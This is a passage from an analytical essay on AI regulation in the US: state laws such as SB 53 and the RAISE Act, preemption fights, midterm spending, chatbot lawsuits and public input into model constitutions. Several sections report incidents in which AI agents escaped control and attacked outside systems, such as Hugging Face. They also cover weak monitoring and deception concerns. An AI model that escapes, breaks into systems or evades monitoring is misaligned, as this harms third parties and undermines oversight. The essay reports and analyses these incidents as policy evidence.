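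Polls are also unclear about who voters want to make the rules. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025), 28% of 1,001 registered voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. But *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported that voters trusted states over the federal government by more than three to one. Verasight's *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026) reported that 43% of 2,840 voters said AI companies should be responsible for AI safety. Those voters did not necessarily want companies to set the rules, since "responsible" can also mean having to do the work, and 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

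The wording of a question can reverse a poll's result. In August 2024, Californians were debating SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Days later the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. The Chamber had told respondents that small startups might owe tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state. But the bill was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train.

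Even large and steady majorities often don't get the law they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. When 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it within four years only about 43% of the time. The lack of a federal AI law so far is therefore fairly normal, and doesn't by itself show that AI companies have unusual power.

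### A veto in California

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

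That August, Wiener softened the bill, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. He dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

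Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model would be used in risky settings. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A two-thirds vote in each house could have overridden the veto, but California's legislature has not overridden one in more than four decades.

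Newsom counted the companies in his state while deciding whether to regulate them, which illustrates well the structural power that Lindblom described. But the companies also lobbied hard, and prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. We can't tell from the veto which pressure mattered most, or whether Newsom believed his own objections.

### Three narrower laws

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. He had convened an expert group after the veto, and the bill followed its advice to start with transparency. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives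 are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train.

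In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote in the state assembly. As passed, it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. They removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires frontier developers that earn over $500 million a year to publish safety frameworks. It is stricter than California's in one respect, because developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

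Illinois adopted one of the requirements California had dropped. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. The rest of it largely follows California's SB 53, which requires published frameworks and incident reports. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes the Illinois and New York laws as replicas of SB 53.

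Obeying any of the three laws costs a developer much less than delaying a model for months would. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold.

### Attempts to override the states

Preemption is a federal law or policy that prevents states from making their own rules on a subject. AI companies have an ordinary reason to want it, since following one set of rules costs less than following 50. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says the aim is a "harmonized national approach" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But preemption without strong federal rules would remove the country's only frontier safety laws.

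In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI to a large budget bill. Many officials from both parties objected, including 17 Republican governors, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge them in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one depends on persuading judges or pressuring states to back down. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. By May 2026 the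 legal team existed, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws, due within 90 days, had stalled, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

Colorado did retreat from its 2024 law, which covered discrimination by AI systems, for example in hiring and housing, rather than frontier safety. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one that relies mostly on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC said the new version lost "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law from the start and legislators had already postponed it, so the lawsuits may have only hastened its end.

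In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal duties, including outside audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trahan's office said the federal rules would replace the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants a similar law there, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

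The audits and other safety duties went into the separate FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would also have barred states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline under which the federal law would instead set a minimum, and states could keep laws that protect people more. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

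As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that broadly preempts state AI rules. WilmerHale thinks the next Congress is unlikely to pass one, because Democrats have treated federal rules as a minimum and the senator in line to chair the relevant committee opposes overriding the states.

### Money in the midterms

Leading the Future is the AI industry's largest super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Most of its money came from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favoured a single national approach to AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its advertisements would cover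 subjects such as immigration and the economy, sometimes without mentioning AI, presumably because the group didn't expect voters to like its AI policy.

The main group on the other side, Public First, wants tighter rules but depends heavily on an AI company. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

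The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, who ran for Congress in New York City and lost. Other legislators could reasonably conclude that writing an AI safety law invites very well-funded opposition, even if they never face it themselves. A count of wins and losses wouldn't show that deterrent effect.

The industry had much less success afterwards. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI groups had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and campaign finance experts told him the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to Gage, the industry's side had spent $27.9 million by 6 November, while groups that favour safety rules or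 campaign against AI companies' influence had spent $44.4 million.

The results below come from Gage and leave out safe seats that Leading the Future won.

| Group | What it wants | General-election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One federal law that overrides the states | Its three Republicans lost, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; its Democrat won in Florida |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its four Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost |
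| Tomorrow Together | Democrats who oppose AI companies' influence | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | To make AI money a liability for candidates | All five candidates it opposed lost |

*Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Both lost, but Democrats also won more than 40 House seats from Republicans that day, and Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from that of the national swing toward Democrats.

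The results for candidates that the two largest networks supported show how strong the wave was. Of the 13 candidates in the table, all but one fit the pattern of Democrats winning and Republicans losing. Most of Public First's Republicans lost despite its money, and Leading the Future's Democrat won despite the money behind them coming from that network. In that Florida race, the networks backed opposite sides, and the industry's candidate won.

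Voters gave a clearer answer when they could decide directly, voting against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. These measures weren't about safety testing, and many of the voters were probably thinking about water and electricity. But limits on data centres still impose costs on developers. Goldman Sachs told investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American capacity, according to Hashim.

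### What the new Congress can do against a veto

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027. They need 60 votes to get most bills through the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill, two-thirds of each house could override him. With every member voting, that takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

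Hashim still expects a strong law within the first few months of 2027, including mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks the defeat has weakened Trump's hold on Republicans and that AI companies will soften their opposition to avoid annoying Congress. This is one journalist's forecast from the morning after the election, and it depends on Trump signing something he has so far resisted.

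Congress could also put AI rules into a bill that the president badly wants, such as the annual defence bill. The president would then have to accept the rules or reject the whole bill. In November, lawmakers from both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the defence bill.

Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Under the current rules, most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas on their own, while most Senate committees need a vote or the consent of the senior member of the other party, according to The National Law Review's *From 'Lawyer Up' to 'Subpoenas'*. A committee with a legislative purpose can demand emails, internal policies and board minutes. It could find out, for example, whether a developer had shortened its tests to match a rival's launch. Publishing that finding might embarrass the developer but wouldn't require it to test for longer.

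Democrats can also refuse to pass preemption, which leaves the states free to act. The party took full control of six more state governments in November. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's original law, both won seats in Congress. WilmerHale expects such members to try to turn their state laws into federal ones.

### A veto or a delay

Business does not have a veto over AI law. Three large states have passed laws on frontier AI in the past 15 months, and the industry has failed for a year and a half to get a Republican Congress to override state AI laws, despite a sympathetic president.

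Some of what voters want hasn't become law yet because lawmaking is slow. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits from 2026. Illinois will require them from 2028, so on audits the veto looks like a two-year delay, though that is about four generations of models.

But slowness can't explain why neither California nor New York forbids the release of a dangerous model. Both legislatures voted for that rule, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in California and Governor Hochul had it removed in New York. The largest penalties were dropped too. Newsom gave reasons unrelated to investment, and Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's. Still, neither state enacted the provisions that would have cost developers most, which fits Lindblom's view that markets repress change without wholly stopping it.

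The industry was also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53 and gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, which argues for tighter rules, so these victories don't show that voters can beat business when it is united against them. The next Congress may provide a better test. If it passes a bill that includes a power to block dangerous models and Trump vetoes it, the obstacle will be one elected official. If Democrats drop that power before the bill reaches him, that will greatly strengthen the case that business can veto the rules that matter most.

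## Have laws and lawsuits changed what developers do?

California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, and families have been suing chatbot companies since 2024. Developers have added many precautions in that time, but they had other reasons to add them, including attacks by their own models on other companies. A precaution introduced after a law took effect may therefore be unrelated to that law.

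### How to recognise an effect

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a company took a precaution a year before a law required it, the law probably wasn't the cause, unless the company had anticipated it.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report whenever they release a new frontier model. The law's effect should be easier to see in companies that used to publish these reports late. Anthropic already published such reports, so its compliance would not show that the law had changed anything. Google published its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and xAI published its report for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing it that July. If those two companies began publishing reports on time in 2026, the law would be a likely reason.

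Another way to test a law's effect is to compare developers' practices in areas it covers with their practices in areas no law covers, such as access for outside evaluators. If both improved equally, the cause may be pressure from recruits or reporters, or fear of accidents, rather than the law.

### Frameworks older than the law

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Those five had all published frameworks by February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law, and xAI finished its own that August. SB 53 is therefore not the reason these frameworks exist.

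Governments may deserve some credit for developers' safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. Meta and Microsoft published just before the deadline, while xAI published only a draft in time. So the later companies acted when their promise to governments came due, even though they faced no penalty for breaking it, but publishing a framework also required little of them.

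SB 53 did make the frameworks enforceable. It also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These summaries are the change SB 53 most likely caused, since developers had no reason to send them before. They are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain anything useful.

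### The first accusation

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that California had no systematic way to check whether companies followed their frameworks, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

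OpenAI had rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. Its framework requires extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had no definitive way to measure that independence, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

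OpenAI thus wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether the model fell under it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty has become public. But SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so OpenAI took a legal risk by saying it was confident that it had complied. It would not have faced that risk a year earlier.

### One document for the law, another for the company

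Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as its own plan. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real".

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is the weaker of its two frameworks and contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Amodei defended having a separate framework as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

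A law that punishes broken promises but lets each company choose its promises gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that it can finish a certain test before any given release. It can promise the test in a voluntary policy and apologise if it misses one. But if the promise were in a legally binding framework, the developer would have a 65% chance of at least one violation over ten releases, so a prudent lawyer would delete it. The fine would be trivial, but an official finding that it broke a safety law would hurt a company like Anthropic, which relies on its reputation to recruit.

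The second document has some value, because a developer might drop the promise altogether if everything it published were binding. But this means SB 53 enforces the lower of the company's two standards. To enforce a higher one, a legislature would have to write the minimum contents into the law.

### Promises that depend on rivals

SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

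The three developers that wrote the first frameworks have all qualified them because of competitors. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first announce the change and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

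Anthropic went further in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, when it dropped its pledge to pause. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments. The policy lists what Anthropic will do alone and, separately, what it would like every developer to be required to do. The second list is longer and is meant to describe what would keep the whole industry safe, so the difference between the two is a rough measure of how much caution Anthropic thinks is lost to competition.

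These clauses resemble the conditional pledges in Han's models, but they carry no penalty for cheating. Each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct excuses it, and one careless developer could give all the others an excuse at once.

Some revisions made the policies stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind expanded its policy to cover the dangers of models that manipulate people or resist being shut down. Anthropic's new policy extends the company's security measures to threats from its own staff. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after its agents escaped. SB 53 isn't an obvious cause of any of the revisions, whether they made the policies stricter or looser.

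### An attack that nobody had to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. But it didn't require a report when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

This is because the law's definition leaves out many near misses, which are often the best warnings available. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out that losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if it increases the risk of a catastrophe. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill had limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

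The public can't see what developers did report in the first year. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish summaries until January 2027, and they will be anonymous and combined, according to Goodwin (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, argues that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policies. Missing the year's best-known AI incident is a serious fault by that standard too.

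The most revealing disclosures were voluntary. OpenAI itself announced the attack, although it had learned of it from Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, and on 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a batch that the search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

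No law required either search. Anthropic's first disclosure also came five days before a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack, in a letter the Iowa Attorney General published. Embarrassment, concern about further accidents and the prospect of an outsider reading the records all seem more likely motives than SB 53.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, so that developers would have to watch for attacks like the one in July. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. An expert told Fortune that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. The extension might have that effect, but it would also cover a danger that the existing law misses.

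### What outsiders can judge from a risk report

Anthropic's own policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed something that a company wanting only to look good would have left out, which is that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. There were 133 million such chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

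In October METR reviewed the part of the report about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It didn't think Anthropic's safeguards or training would justify that conclusion, and found Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

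They also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who studied the published report carefully would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. Readers can check whether a company's argument makes sense, whether its estimate has changed and which failures it admits, but they can't check what it has left out.

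More access helps reviewers. For a second review, METR received extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had updated it since its previous report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

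Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of what might hold back further acceleration. METR was free to say that these findings had been redacted. The public learned that METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold, but did not get all the information it needed to judge who was right.

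METR's criticism also doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* for February, METR had already concluded that the company's evidence didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. A regulator with the same doubts could have demanded better evidence before the next release.

### Chatbots and minors

Lawsuits have had more visible effects, though mostly on a company that isn't a frontier developer. Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself, allegedly with encouragement from a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. She argued for strict (no-fault) liability, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A federal judge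 let most of the case proceed in May 2025, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia sued. It introduced a separate model for teenagers that December, within days of a suit by two more families. In October 2025 it said it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats, as Fortune reported. The timing fits the lawsuits well, but the company also faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers. The FTC had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and senators proposed banning them for minors the day before the company announced its ban.

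OpenAI also moved quickly after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025. It promised parental controls a week later and introduced them in September, while denying responsibility for his death. Press coverage can evidently prompt changes too. In the week of the Raine suit, Meta tightened its chatbots' replies to teenagers because Reuters had exposed guidelines that let the chatbots flirt with children.

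Families' lawsuits may have their widest effect on legislation. In September 2026 California adopted Adam's Law, which will apply even to companies that no family has sued. It will require them to assess the risks to children before releasing a companion chatbot. It will also limit children's use by default to an hour at a time and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

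Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families, told Bloomberg Law that Character.AI's age limit didn't change the incentives behind the product's design, since adults are vulnerable too. Banning one group of users is usually cheaper than redesigning a product for everyone. The settlement left open whether strict liability applies to chatbots. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expects a long period of litigation.

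Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The lawsuits and the loss of its teenage users may both have contributed. In early December the company said that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for the platform, which would keep running if a court approved the sale. The buyer of a bankrupt business usually takes it free of old claims, and the claimants share the proceeds with other creditors. If outstanding claims came to a hypothetical $300 million, the entire sale price would pay only about 11 cents on the dollar.

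A bankruptcy on this scale should frighten investors in other chatbot companies. It does less to make the product safer, because the new owner can run the same service without paying claims over its past conduct. Before the auction, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats. The company then said it would transfer adults' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

### Suing over harm that hasn't happened

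The suits over chatbots could work because the harm was traceable to one product and a later change could still protect other children. Character.AI announced its ban 20 months after Setzer died in February 2024. A change that comes so long after the harm is of little use if the first accident is a catastrophe. Amodei and Mowshowitz both reject the idea that liability alone can ensure safety.

Under public nuisance law, a state can ask a court to order someone to remove a danger to the public, without waiting for a victim to claim damages. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over the July attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's nuisance and unfair competition laws, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, weeks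 before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping.

California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had found, and pointed to safeguards it had strengthened since July. The suit can't have caused those earlier improvements, but the state's investigation, which had begun by September, might have encouraged some of them.

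The investigation has produced some information, but not yet a full account. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint states that OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all these incidents.

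California sued OpenAI despite strong financial reasons not to. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that AI companies brought the state $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Lindblom would expect a state in that position to hesitate, but Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, and the attorney general doesn't have to balance the budget.

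If Bonta wins, a court could order OpenAI to test its models in better isolated environments before anyone dies. Judges would find it harder to decide whether a model is too dangerous to train. Bonta also had an actual attack to describe, and he would have much less evidence to show a judge about a dangerous model that had never escaped.

Lawsuits over near misses could also discourage developers from looking for and recording them, since any escape a company records might be cited in a complaint. American aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by generally not penalizing pilots for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for a developer that reports an escape within days and increase it for one that waits to hear from the victim.

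## Have public consultations changed what developers do?

Developers can ask the public what it wants without waiting for a law or a lawsuit. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and several smaller companies have surveyed, interviewed or brought together more than 130,000 people. Many of these consultations were about how a model should answer, which is partly a matter of safety because it includes what the model refuses to do. But the race between developers depends more on decisions such as how long a company tests a model and how soon it trains the next one. A company could therefore follow all the public's advice about its chatbot's answers without slowing down.

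### From a thousand Americans to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to involve the public in AI, invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). They wanted to turn the answers into a constitution for a model. A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. People who knew nothing about generative AI couldn't take part, because a trial run without that filter had produced poor data.

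Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they got from the public's statements to a trained model:

1. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, starting with 21 that the organisers had written. After 30 votes they could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
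3. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other.
4. Researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
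5. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. In this kind of training, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the preferred kind of answer becomes more likely.

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed with it, it scored 0.77 and passed. If 95% and 60% agreed, it scored 0.57 and failed, even though more than 80% of all participants might have supported it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group, and with just two groups, most minorities have no such protection.

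About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it showed less bias than the standard model in all nine social categories of a standard test. It did about as well as the standard model in mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%) and general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%), and people who tried both found them about equally helpful and harmless. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

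Only the constitutions differed, so they probably caused these differences. But Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether a model obeyed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

### How democratic was it?

Ovadya and colleagues put this exercise at Level 1 on their scale of 0 to 5, because the public gave advice and Anthropic decided what to do with it. Their questions about process quality help show whether the exercise could have supported a higher level.

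| Was the process… | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Representative? | The sample matched the population on four traits but not on race, and left out people unfamiliar with AI | Fair |
| Informed? | Participants got instructions and a page of common questions, but heard no experts | Weak |
| Deliberative? | They voted on each other's statements without discussing them | Weak |
| Substantive? | Researchers could train a model on the results, but nobody decided which principle wins when two conflict | Fair |
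| Robust? | Moderators filtered the statements, but nobody had much reason to manipulate the vote | Untested |
| Easy to follow? | The researchers published the data, the code and both constitutions | Strong |

Anthropic could easily have adopted the public's principles on a technical level, since it had already trained a model on them. But it hadn't promised to use them in a product, and no contract or law required it to. Outside the company, few Americans knew about the consultation, and no independent body was responsible for checking what became of the results.

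On this evidence, the process was good enough to advise a company but not to bind one, because the participants had not heard from experts or discussed anything together. Anthropic could have reached Level 2 by deciding in advance how it would merge, reword and reject statements, and by adopting the rest unless it used a veto. It would have given up little by doing so, because the statements were only about the model's answers.

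### What reached Claude

Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from the public's constitution to train a model it released. The clause encourages respect for the rights of people with disabilities.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a 79-page constitution for Claude. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, criticises the new document for neither mentioning the 2023 experiment nor using any of its lessons. That may be slightly too harsh. Anthropic asks Claude in it to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, which is close to the impartiality the public wanted, though the company could have reached that principle without consulting anyone.

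Anthropic mainly consulted specialists on the new constitution. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions experts in law, psychology and philosophy, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* adds that several Claude models contributed. The company has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026).

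One of these discussions led to a safety experiment. Scholars described how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, and Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude used it just before important actions and misbehaved much less often in several internal tests. The researchers don't yet know whether the reminder itself or just the pause caused the improvement. The scholars contributed to this work as outsiders, but Anthropic chose them for their expertise, so they didn't represent the public.

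*Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, reports that some Christians at one meeting wondered at first whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. Brian Green, a Catholic ethicist who attended, found the staff sincere and keen to learn, though the company could have been looking for allies as well.

Joe Carlsmith, who helped to write the constitution, argues in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that publishing it also gives the public some influence, because people can see what a company intends, criticise it and choose between AI products accordingly. Abiri replies that transparency doesn't make the company accountable to the people its document affects. A customer who dislikes Claude's values can switch to a competitor, but someone harmed by another person's use of Claude can't. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's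 Constitution* notes that the document doesn't specify who has to approve changes to it.

### Ranking answers for OpenAI

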